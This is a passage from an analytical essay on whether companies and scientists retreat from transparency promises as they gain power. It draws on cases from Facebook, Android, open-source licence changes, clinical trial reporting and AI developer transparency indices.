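Musk said that scammers and people manipulating opinion were abusing the free API. A small fee might deter them, but security doesn't seem to require charging a university half a million dollars a year. Twitter was also losing advertisers and had large debts. Reddit, a smaller discussion site, announced charges in April 2023 and objected to AI companies training on its data without paying. Any site with a large stock of human conversation could have made the same complaint, whether or not it led a market. Twitter therefore had several reasons to restrict access,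 and the change of owner was probably the most important.

### Did Facebook weaken privacy as its rivals vanished?

Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook won its market by promising privacy and broke the promise when people had no alternative. A privacy promise is partly a promise to reveal less, so it is not quite a transparency promise. It resembles one because the company makes it while seeking users, who then find it hard to leave.

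Facebook's early policy said the company did not and would not use cookies (small files that identify a browser) to collect private information. In November 2007 it launched Beacon, which told users' friends what those users had bought on other websites. Users protested, some business partners withdrew, and Facebook backed down. In 2010 it introduced the Like button for other websites and said it would not use the button to track people for advertising. In June 2014 it announced that it would use people's browsing on other sites and apps to choose which ads to show them. By then MySpace had collapsed, Google's rival network was struggling, and Google was about to close its older network, Orkut.

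In 2009 Facebook also promised its users a vote on changes to its policies, binding if 30% of them took part. In late 2012 it proposed to abolish the votes. About 88% of those who voted opposed the proposal, but they numbered fewer than 700,000 out of a billion users, so the result did not bind the company. The threshold had stayed at 30%, but Facebook had grown so much that reaching it now took 300 million voters, and promising to follow a vote carried little risk.

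The sequence Srinivasan describes closely fits time inconsistency, since Facebook honoured its users' wishes when they could leave and ignored them later. Beacon complicates the argument because Facebook used it to try to track purchases when MySpace was still ahead. This suggests that Facebook wanted the data all along and that competition only delayed its collection. Srinivasan would reply that competition is supposed to cause that delay.

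The timing also has other explanations. Facebook went public in May 2012, just as its users were moving to phones, where it had barely begun to sell advertising, and its investors wanted more revenue. Google and many smaller advertising firms were already tracking people across websites, so more competition might not have protected users' privacy. And in May 2014, when its lead was near its peak, Facebook changed the default audience for new users' first posts from everyone to friends only. This gave users more privacy from other people, at little cost to Facebook's advertising revenue, while the company was loosening other privacy protections.

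The courts did not settle the question. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook in December 2020, alleging that it had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, now called Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, and he found that the agency had not done so, because people treated TikTok and YouTube as substitutes. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends.

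The ruling that the FTC failed to prove its case about 2025 makes it difficult to blame Meta's recent conduct on a lack of competition. It is weaker evidence about 2014, when TikTok did not exist, so Srinivasan could still be right about that period.

### Android's move behind closed doors

Google released the code of Android, its operating system for phones, in 2008, when it was trying to catch up with Apple's iPhone. An open system attracted manufacturers that did not want to depend on a competitor. Android ran on about four in five new smartphones by 2013.

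The first notable retreat came before that, in 2011, when Google withheld the code of Honeycomb, a version of Android for tablets, and said it was not ready for other devices. Google published the code later that year along with the next version. It also put more of its new features into its own closed apps, which manufacturers could include only if they accepted its conditions. Android's code remained open, but phones that ran only that code became less attractive to buyers.

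In March 2025 Google said it would develop all of Android in private and publish the code when each version was finished. Previously, outsiders could follow the development of some parts. Google said keeping public and private copies in sync took a lot of work, which is believable, since developers often complain about merging two versions of the same code. In January 2026 it cut code releases to two a year.

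This promise has weakened because the code is published later, though outsiders can still read, modify and use it once it is out. Phone makers that work with Google still get early access. The delay most hurts independent developers and journalists who used to find unannounced features in the unfinished code.

Android had led the market for more than a decade by 2025, so if its lead caused the move to private development, the effect was slow. The lead could still have made the move possible. A manufacturer that disliked private development might have chosen another system in 2008, but by 2025 it had almost no alternative. Google could save itself some work without worrying that manufacturers would leave, whereas a challenger might have accepted the extra work to keep them.

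### Four software companies and their licences

MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each built a business around open-source software, which anyone may use, change and sell. All four later adopted licences that made it difficult or impossible for competitors to sell the software as an online service. People could still read the code, so these cases are better evidence about openness to rivals than about openness to inspection.

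The database company MongoDB was the first to act, introducing the Server Side Public License (SSPL) in October 2018, a year after going public. Under this licence, a company that offers the software as a service must also publish the code of the systems it uses to manage the service. Few cloud companies would accept that condition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which decides what counts as an open-source licence, has not approved the SSPL.

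Elastic and Redis had made explicit promises. In *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, told users, "We will remain an open source company." Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, later quoted another Elastic page from that spring, which said the company had not changed the open licence on the code of Elasticsearch, its search software, "and we never will". AWS was a rival with reason to embarrass Elastic, but WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* also reported that Elastic had gone back on its promise. Redis (2018) was just as definite about its database, which used the permissive BSD licence: "It is BSD and will always remain BSD."

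Elastic changed its licence in early 2021, and Redis did so in March 2024. Both blamed cloud companies that sold the software without contributing much to it. Elastic complained in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that this diverted money that would otherwise have gone back into the product.

The complaint that cloud providers were free-riding was reasonable but not new. AWS had sold an Elasticsearch service since 2015 and a Redis service since 2013. Redis made the same complaint in the post that contained its promise, accusing cloud providers of earning hundreds of millions of dollars from code they had not written. So free-riding alone can't explain why Redis kept its licence in 2018 and dropped it in 2024.

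Elastic has a better case that its situation had changed. According to VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch*, AWS launched its own package of Elasticsearch in early 2019 with support from other large companies, including Netflix. AWS presented this as a response to Elastic's decision to mix restricted code with open-source code, so each company could say that the other had started the dispute. Hall (2021), in *Is Elastic Stretching the Truth in Its Spat With AWS Over Elasticsearch*, doubted that AWS was the main reason for the new licence and called the change a typical move for a company built on open-source software.

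Redis chose the SSPL under a chief executive, Trollope, who had not made the company's 2018 promise. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) wrote that the company made the decision after he had joined and spent a year considering alternatives. At Elastic, Banon both made the promise and announced the change.

Elastic and Redis led their own niches, but the rival that worried them was part of one of the largest companies in the world. Tian and Yu found that companies redact more in a similar situation, when a competitor with more money moves into their product markets. HashiCorp's Terraform, which companies use to set up their cloud systems, also led its field, but several of the firms selling services around it were small start-ups. HashiCorp also said that some vendors took without giving back. Of the four companies, HashiCorp looks most like a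 leader shutting out weaker rivals.

### Why Elastic and Redis came back

Anyone unhappy with a new licence can create a fork by taking the last open version and developing it separately. Each of the three later licence changes led to a fork. The table lists regular outside contributors, meaning people not employed by the company who made at least ten changes to Elasticsearch, or five to the others, in the year before the new licence.

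| Software | New licence | Fork | Regular outside contributors | Return to an open licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | 3, with under 1% of added and deleted lines | Announced August 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | 2, with under 1% | None before IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, eight days later | 12, with 12% of added lines and 15% of deleted ones | May 2025 |

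The Elasticsearch figures come from Walli, Foster and colleagues, in *Forked Communities*, and the others from *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2025). Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Redis had a dozen, who had made 54% of the separate changes to its code, though most of those changes were small. It had none in the six months after the new licence. Over the same period, Valkey attracted 29 regular contributors from 10 companies, including Amazon, Google and Tencent. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) found that 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

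Redis returned to open-source licensing after 13 months and Elastic after about three and a half years. HashiCorp did not return while it was independent, even though 31 people from 11 companies worked regularly on OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, in its first year. None of them had contributed to Terraform before. This order is consistent with the idea that losing contributors pushes companies back to openness, but three cases are too few to show it.

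Redis also lost users' attention when several Linux distributions replaced it with Valkey, because people who installed the default option no longer came across Redis (Linuxiac, *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis*, 2025). By the time Redis returned to open source, Valkey had more than 700 contributors (The Stack, *Redis reverts to open-source*).

Trollope wrote that the restrictive licence had achieved its goal, because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, rejoined the company in late 2024 and argued for an open licence. He found that colleagues were already debating the question, and he did not claim credit for the result. He thought the SSPL had failed because the software community never accepted it as open.

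The Valkey fork very probably contributed to Redis's return, because "the community" that Redis wanted back had largely gone to Valkey. None of these people wrote that Valkey forced the return, however. Without the fork, unhappy developers could have complained but would have had no obvious place to go.

Elastic, however, said when it announced its return to open source that the restrictive licence had worked. Banon had expected a fork and wanted AWS to sell its product under another name. He said that three years later AWS was fully invested in OpenSearch, customers no longer confused the two products, and Elastic could safely return to open source. He denied that the original change had been a mistake or that the company was reversing it because business was bad.

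Any company would say that, but the dates give it some support. OpenSearch appeared within about ten weeks of the new licence. If it had been taking customers that Elastic could win back with an open licence, waiting more than three years would have been expensive. Elastic also had hardly any outside contributors to lose. But OpenSearch may have become a threat only slowly, and Banon was plainly tired of arguing about whether he could call his software open source.

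The forks therefore seem to have mattered in both cases, for different reasons. Redis needed to win people back, which is when time inconsistency predicts that openness will become attractive again. At Elastic, if Banon's account is right, the fork lowered the proprietary cost of openness because AWS no longer needed Elastic's code. Neither company's return to openness fits the idea that it had simply learned openness wasn't worth the trouble.

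Neither company restored what it had promised in 2018. Both added the AGPL, an OSI-approved licence, as one of several options. Unlike their original licences, the AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the modifications. Redis had moved its add-on modules away from the AGPL in 2018. It said at the time that it did so partly because some large companies had policies against using AGPL software, and partly because the licence did not stop cloud providers from selling the software as a service.

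## Does scientific openness fail for the same reason?

Scientists often break promises of openness, and most of them have no lead to protect, so power cannot be the usual reason. Many who offer to share their data never reply to requests for it. Their record shows roughly how often openness fails when the promiser has gained little or nothing.

### Data "available on request"

Many journals ask authors to state whether the data behind a paper is available, and authors often say they will provide it on request. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tested such offers in a study published in 2022. They reviewed more than 3,500 papers that 333 open-access journals had published in January 2019, and requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it. Only 123 authors (6.9%) sent usable data, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*. The Publication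 Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) reports that only 14% replied, so about half of those who replied sent usable data.

Some authors failed to share their data for reasons unrelated to power. They lacked consent or ethical approval, had left the project, or had misplaced the data. Authors without consent could not have kept the promise even when it was published, so it was careless or insincere from the start, but those who later lost the files may have meant it.

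Time inconsistency could still play a part on a small scale. Offering to share data may help an author get a paper accepted, but after publication, sharing brings extra work and the risk that someone will find a mistake. If this is the cause, a promise can weaken after a gain as small as one published paper, which makes nobody dependent on its author.

Smaller studies found much the same. For *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, researchers wrote to 38 authors who had indicated that their data were available. Sixteen replied and six sent data. In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) asked for data from ten authors whose journals explicitly required sharing. Four refused, even after Savage and Vickers reminded them of the rule.

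Publishing in a prestigious journal did not guarantee openness. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 clinical trials in three leading medical journals. Researchers declared that they would share data from 334 of the trials, but only two data sets were publicly available on a journal's website. This is a strict test, since researchers can keep a promise to share data on request without putting anything online.

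A journal policy can also change what authors write without changing what data outsiders can get. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* covers 65 trials published before a data-sharing policy and 65 published after it. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. Five of the later papers offered data on request, but none of those five teams answered.

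### Which scientists withhold

In a study published in 1997, David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed life scientists at 50 leading US research universities. Of the 2,167 who responded, about 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and 9% had refused to share results with another university scientist in that time. Patent applications were the most common reason for delay, but some scientists wanted to protect their lead or slow the spread of unwelcome findings. Scientists who were commercialising their research had about three times the odds of delaying publication and two and a half times the odds of refusing to share. Scientists who published more were also slightly more likely to refuse.

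The link with publishing fits the idea that standing makes people less open, but successful scientists probably receive more requests too. A survey by Eric Campbell and colleagues, published in 2002, shows why this matters. It covered 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists. Of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for information, data or materials behind published work, 47% had met at least one refusal in three years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Yet colleagues had turned down only about 10% of all such requests. If each request has a 10% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in n requests is:

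1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each request independently has a 10% chance of being refused, a scientist who makes six requests has a 47% chance of at least one refusal. Similarly, a well-known scientist who receives ten requests has a 65% chance of refusing at least one, compared with 19% for an obscure scientist who receives two, even if both are equally willing to share.

The geneticists who admitted withholding data mostly gave ordinary reasons. About 80% said that producing what the other person wanted took too much effort, 64% said they were protecting a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% said they were protecting their own.

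Later surveys also link withholding to commercial ties. In Blumenthal's 2006 study, which defined withholding more broadly, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists said they had done it. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that these scientists were more likely to have relationships with industry beyond research funding. Among trainees, who have the least standing, 8% had refused a request. Refusal was more common among those with industry support or in highly competitive groups, according to ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees*.

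Trainees with company funding have very little power, so these results fit an explanation based on proprietary cost better than one based on standing. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* explains that corporate sponsors restrict early publication to protect their financial interests, and that universities often support this to keep their right to patent. However, all these surveys rely on self-reports, and scientists may forget or understate their own refusals.

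### Do large sponsors hide more trials?

Clinical trials offer a better test of the effect of size, because public registers show who has reported results. A 2007 US law requires the organisations responsible for many trials, known as sponsors, to post results on the ClinicalTrials.gov register within a year of collecting the main data. Detailed rules took effect in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

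DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials that were due to report under these rules by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials and met the deadline for 40.9%. They estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but found no sign that it had collected any.

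Large sponsors reported on time much more often than small ones. DeVito and colleagues divided the trials into quarters by how many trials the sponsor had registered. Trials in the top quarter had 11.8 times the odds of on-time reporting of those in the bottom quarter. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a small sponsor had a 20% chance of reporting on time, a large one would have a chance of about 75%. Companies also did better than universities and hospitals. US government agencies had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of trials on time.

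The pattern was similar in Europe. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that 49.5% of 7,274 trials whose results were due had reported them. The rate was 77.9% for the sponsors with the most trials and 18.4% for those with the fewest. Commercial sponsors reported results for 68.1% of their due trials, and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%.

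So established organisations were more likely to meet this obligation, the opposite of what we would expect if high standing were enough to make organisations secretive. A large drug company can employ people to file these reports and will need the regulator's goodwill for its next product. But a sponsor that runs many trials does not necessarily lead its market, and comparing large and small sponsors at one moment cannot show how any of them changed as it grew.

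Overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Companies that miss the deadline may do so on purpose more often than other sponsors. In an FDA press release (2026), the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. However, two lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) said that sponsors may not know about the deadline or may forget it.

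Academics seem to prioritize the kind of publication that earns them credit. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials. Researchers had published 69% of them as journal articles, but only 46% had summary results in a register.

### What outside pressure changed

By January 2018, 49 major non-commercial sponsors in Europe had reported results for 147 of the 983 trials whose results were due, or 15%. By May 2021 they had reported 1,332 of 2,134, or 62%, according to *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting* (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2022). The major British sponsors reached 94%, while the French were below 2% and the Spanish at zero. Dal-Ré and colleagues suggest that campaigning and political interest explain the British lead. A parliamentary committee had pressed British universities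 about their missing results.

Leading British universities did far worse at reporting results on the American register, where they faced much less pressure. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of their due trials on that register had no summary results. US law required results for only four of these 1,468 trials. The two registers cover different kinds of trial, and some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. Even so, the universities' standing can hardly explain the gap between the registers, since it was the same for both.

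A legal duty to post results may help even when nobody collects fines. In *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covers one class of diabetes drugs, 110 of the 124 trials subject to the US law had posted results, compared with only 177 of the other 687 completed trials. The trials that the law covers probably differ in other ways, such as having more company funding, so the duty may not explain the whole difference.

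| Register | Date | Trials due | Share without results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old EU register | January 2018 | 7,274 | 50.5% |
| US register | September 2019 | 4,209 | 36.2% |
| Old EU register | May 2021 | 13,709 | 29.8% |
| US register | Early 2026 | Not stated | 29.6% |
| New EU register | Study reported in May 2026 | 234 | 41.9% |
| New EU register | September 2026 | Not stated | Under 10% |

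The FDA's 2026 figure comes from its own analysis of trials that the law very probably covers, so it may not be strictly comparable with the 2019 figure. The agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026. Al-Faruque found no fines on the agency's tracking page for the previous five years. The FDA had earlier agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but rejected a petition for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

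The new EU trial register began under a law that took effect in 2022. Of the first 234 trials due to report there, 116 did so on time, 20 reported late and 98 had no substantive results (Bruckner, 2026, *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*). Some sponsors had uploaded documents that left out the number of participants. Twenty health groups complained to the European Medicines Agency in June 2026. The agency then began publishing the share of results that were missing, which it put below 10% (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

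Part of this apparent rapid improvement may come from differences in counting. Regulators do not appear to check whether an uploaded document contains the required results, and the agency knows about deadline extensions that outsiders cannot see.

### Daily release and the race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read human DNA, made one of the strictest transparency promises in science. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed to release stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours, and to put finished sequence into public databases immediately. Major funders backed these Bermuda Principles and made rapid release a condition of their grants. The short deadline left laboratories little time to find out whether a sequence was valuable before releasing it. The project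 largely kept to rapid release until it finished in 2003.

Celera Genomics, founded in 1998 under the geneticist Craig Venter, tried to be the first to sequence the human genome. Venter told Congress that June that Celera would release data at least every three months and publish the complete sequence. But Celera planned to earn money by selling access to its database, and it did not keep to the quarterly schedule. When it published its draft in February 2001, it kept the sequence on its own website. Academics could download a limited amount each week but could not pass it on, and they needed a signed agreement to get more. Commercial users had to subscribe or accept separate terms.

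Celera narrowed its promise during the race, before it had secured a lead. The public project was giving away much of what Celera wanted to sell, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera put its sequence into the public domain in 2005, after its subscription business had faded. Proprietary cost explains this history well, because Celera was secretive until it could no longer sell the data. The public laboratories had the opposite incentive because their funding depended on releasing data.

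### AlphaFold's code

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) that predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020. Researchers complained for months that DeepMind had revealed too little about it. In June 2021, days after a university laboratory posted details of a rival system, RoseTTAFold, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promised a full paper with open-source code. DeepMind published both in July, along with the model's parameters, and soon opened a free database of predicted structures. DeepMind became more open after its win, perhaps because a rival was about to make secrecy less valuable.

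AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It could also predict how proteins interact with DNA and with small molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that their parent, Alphabet, had set up in 2021. *Nature* published their paper without the code, which the journal normally expects authors to provide. Outsiders got a written outline of the method and a free website that limited how many predictions they could run each day and which molecules they could test.

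Hundreds of researchers signed a letter of protest. Within days of publication, a DeepMind executive promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and DeepMind did so in November 2024. But academics had to apply for the parameters, and the licence prohibited commercial use.

DeepMind does not seem to have promised that AlphaFold 3 would be as open as AlphaFold 2, so the 2024 paper fell short of expectations more than it broke a promise. DeepMind led the field both times, so gaining a lead cannot explain the difference. The commercial value of the code had changed. Isomorphic had signed deals with two large drug companies in January 2024, and a model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins was central to its business. *Nature* also cited the risk of misuse when it defended its decision. That risk could justify vetting people who wanted the parameters, but it does not explain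 a ban on commercial use.

### How much failure needs no gain in power

The baseline rate of broken promises depends heavily on the kind of promise. About 93% of the researchers in Gabelica's study failed to provide data they had offered to share. By September 2019, American sponsors had not reported 36% of the trials they were legally required to report. Dal-Ré and colleagues found that the ten largest commercial sponsors in Europe had failed to report only 1.2% of theirs by May 2021.

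When most people break a promise even without power, a single broken promise is weak evidence about the effect of power. Suppose 93% of ordinary promisers ignore a request, and so does every promiser who has newly gained power. A failure is then only 1.08 times as likely from a powerful promiser as from an ordinary one (100 ÷ 93), so seeing one tells us almost nothing about the effect of power. If ordinary promisers failed 5% of the time and powerful ones 50%, a failure would be ten times as likely from a powerful promiser.

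OpenAI's refusal to share its conflict-of-interest policy is closer to the first case, because the company had offered to provide the document on request. A company with a legal department is less likely than a lone researcher to lose a file or overlook an email, so its baseline failure rate is probably below 93%, though how far below is unclear. Failing to publish a named document by a promised date would be stronger evidence, if similar organisations without a lead usually publish theirs on time.

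## Have AI developers become less transparent as they have grown?

The best-known scorecard of AI developers' openness shows a steep fall between 2024 and 2025, while the industry was growing quickly, but much of that fall comes from changes in which companies took part and how the researchers gathered information. Some companies, notably Meta and OpenAI, did stop publishing information they used to publish. But Anthropic scored higher in 2025 than in 2023 despite growing enormously, and the leading developers disclose more about safety than most of those behind them.

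### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no test of whether a company has disclosed a particular piece of information, and each is worth one point.

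*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 34 "upstream" indicators about the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. A high score means broad disclosure, so a company could earn one with an unsafe model if it described the model fully.

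In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on every indicator, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise.

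The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Only six companies were scored all three times, so the averages cover different groups of companies. No later edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
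| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Three more companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18.

### How much of the fall comes from measurement

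The average score fell 17 points from 2024 to 2025, largely because the companies in the index changed. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell 6 points, from 55 to 49. Turnover accounts for the other 11 points. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they searched for public documents. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which disclosed new information on about 17 indicators per company and account for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and the other six scored 25. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so they may have lost points for information they would have disclosed in a report.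 Without those two companies, the average fell only from 56 in 2024 to 54 in 2025.

Declining to submit a transparency report is itself a small retreat from openness. According to the results page of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. One company that refused said its team was too busy. On six indicators that any outsider could check, such as whether a model's weights are public, the companies that did not write reports averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for those that did.

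The researchers also rewrote most of the indicators, keeping only 9 of the 100 unchanged, adapting 36 from older ones and writing 55 new ones. Some points became harder to earn. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other points became easier to earn, because a company can now get one by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

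These changes make it hard to say how much less open Meta and OpenAI became. Both companies wrote their own reports in both years, so the reporting method does not explain why Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14. The new indicators may explain part of the declines, but IBM and Writer were scored on the same indicators and did much better than before.

Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. Its 2024 report described Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, but in 2025 the researchers assessed Medium 3, a closed model, without a report from the company.

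### Disclosures that disappeared

Wan and colleagues also looked for cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had once published. Each comparison follows one company on one subject, which avoids most of the problems with comparing total scores.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | That Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | Nothing about its supplier |
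| OpenAI | How reviewers and automated systems catch misuse, and what penalties follow | Much less, such as a remark that the model can refuse some image requests |
| Meta | The type and number of chips it used for training | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number |
| Meta | Which kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 | No equivalent for Llama 4 |
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data, and its energy use and carbon emissions | None of these |
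| Amazon | That it would tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch | That it does not publish its rules for new versions |

These losses vary in importance. Meta's total hours of chip use still give outsiders some idea of how much computing went into the model, but they have no figure for AI21 Labs' emissions. Meta's omissions probably have a common cause, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

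AI21 Labs, which is far smaller than the others, also stopped disclosing some information, but it still finished third in the 2025 index. Market leaders are therefore not the only companies that drop disclosures. Dropping one does not necessarily break a promise, because a company that describes its chips once has not promised to do so for every later model.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave specific reasons. It said that rivals, and possibly attackers, could work out its methods by combining the exact amount of computing with other details.

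These are almost textbook descriptions of proprietary cost, but companies have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. A company that withholds this information because it fears being sued is unlikely to say so on a public form.

### The same questions for every release

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing indicators by applying 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 open-weight releases from 17 model families. The indicators cover pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

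Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within the same family. The later release scored lower in 11 of 24 comparisons, higher in six and the same in seven. In total, they counted 38 disclosures lost and 28 gained.

| Family | Developer | Scores in order of release (out of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Meta | 10, 6, 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Phi | Microsoft | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
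| Qwen | Alibaba | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Gemma | Google | 5, 5, 4 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | Ai2, a nonprofit | 15, 17, 17 |

Meta disclosed less about its training data after the first Llama model. Its report on that model named the data sources and gave the proportion from each, while later reports described the data only in broad categories. Llama 2 came out about five months after the first model, when Meta was still trying to win over developers, so a market lead probably doesn't explain the change.

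DeepSeek's record fits the claim about market lead somewhat better. Its score dropped with each of its last three releases, two of them after its R1 model made it famous around the world in January 2025. But each drop was only one indicator, and the first came in December 2024, before R1.

A total score can also stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3's report dropped three disclosures and added three others. It gives more information about the type of data and the chips, and less about the amount of computing and who supplied it.

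Islam and Zaman avoid claiming that developers withdrew information. A company that reused its old data without saying so would lose points, even though the old description was still accurate. Documentation for older models has also had more time to accumulate. The audit covers only open-weight models, so it excludes the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

The audit helps explain Mistral's fall in the transparency index. In 2024, the company earned 15 upstream points with its own report on Mistral 7B. Islam and Zaman's audit gave the same model 1 point out of 24. Its indicators are stricter and narrower, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that Mistral's documents had never contained much detail about how it built the model. Mistral's score fell by 2025 partly because it no longer included the answers the company had written for the index.

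### Why the leaders come top elsewhere

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and has a section on information sharing. A panel of experts read the evidence and gave letter grades from A to F. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives the grades from about seven months earlier.

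| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, winter 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | A− | B+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 41 | C | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | B | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | C− | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D− | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D+ | D |
| Mistral | 18 | Not graded | D− |
| xAI | 14 | C | D |
| Z.ai | Not scored | C− | D |

A company with 35 points out of 100 in one index can receive a B− in the other because the two measure different things. The institute's section has ten indicators, none of which covers training data or computing power. The two on technical documents assess whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a description of how the model should behave. Others cover incident reporting and how openly the company's leaders discuss extreme risks.

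Five of the ten indicators record whether a company takes part in something, such as signing the EU Code of Practice or answering the institute's own survey. Another covers its stance on AI regulation. A company could therefore improve its grade by supporting a law, without telling the public anything new about its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly open about what their models should do but very secretive about how they build them. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a description of intended behaviour, and it received the best grade from the institute's panel. In the transparency index, it earned full marks for explaining how its model should behave and how people may use it, but it and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, which cover how models are built.

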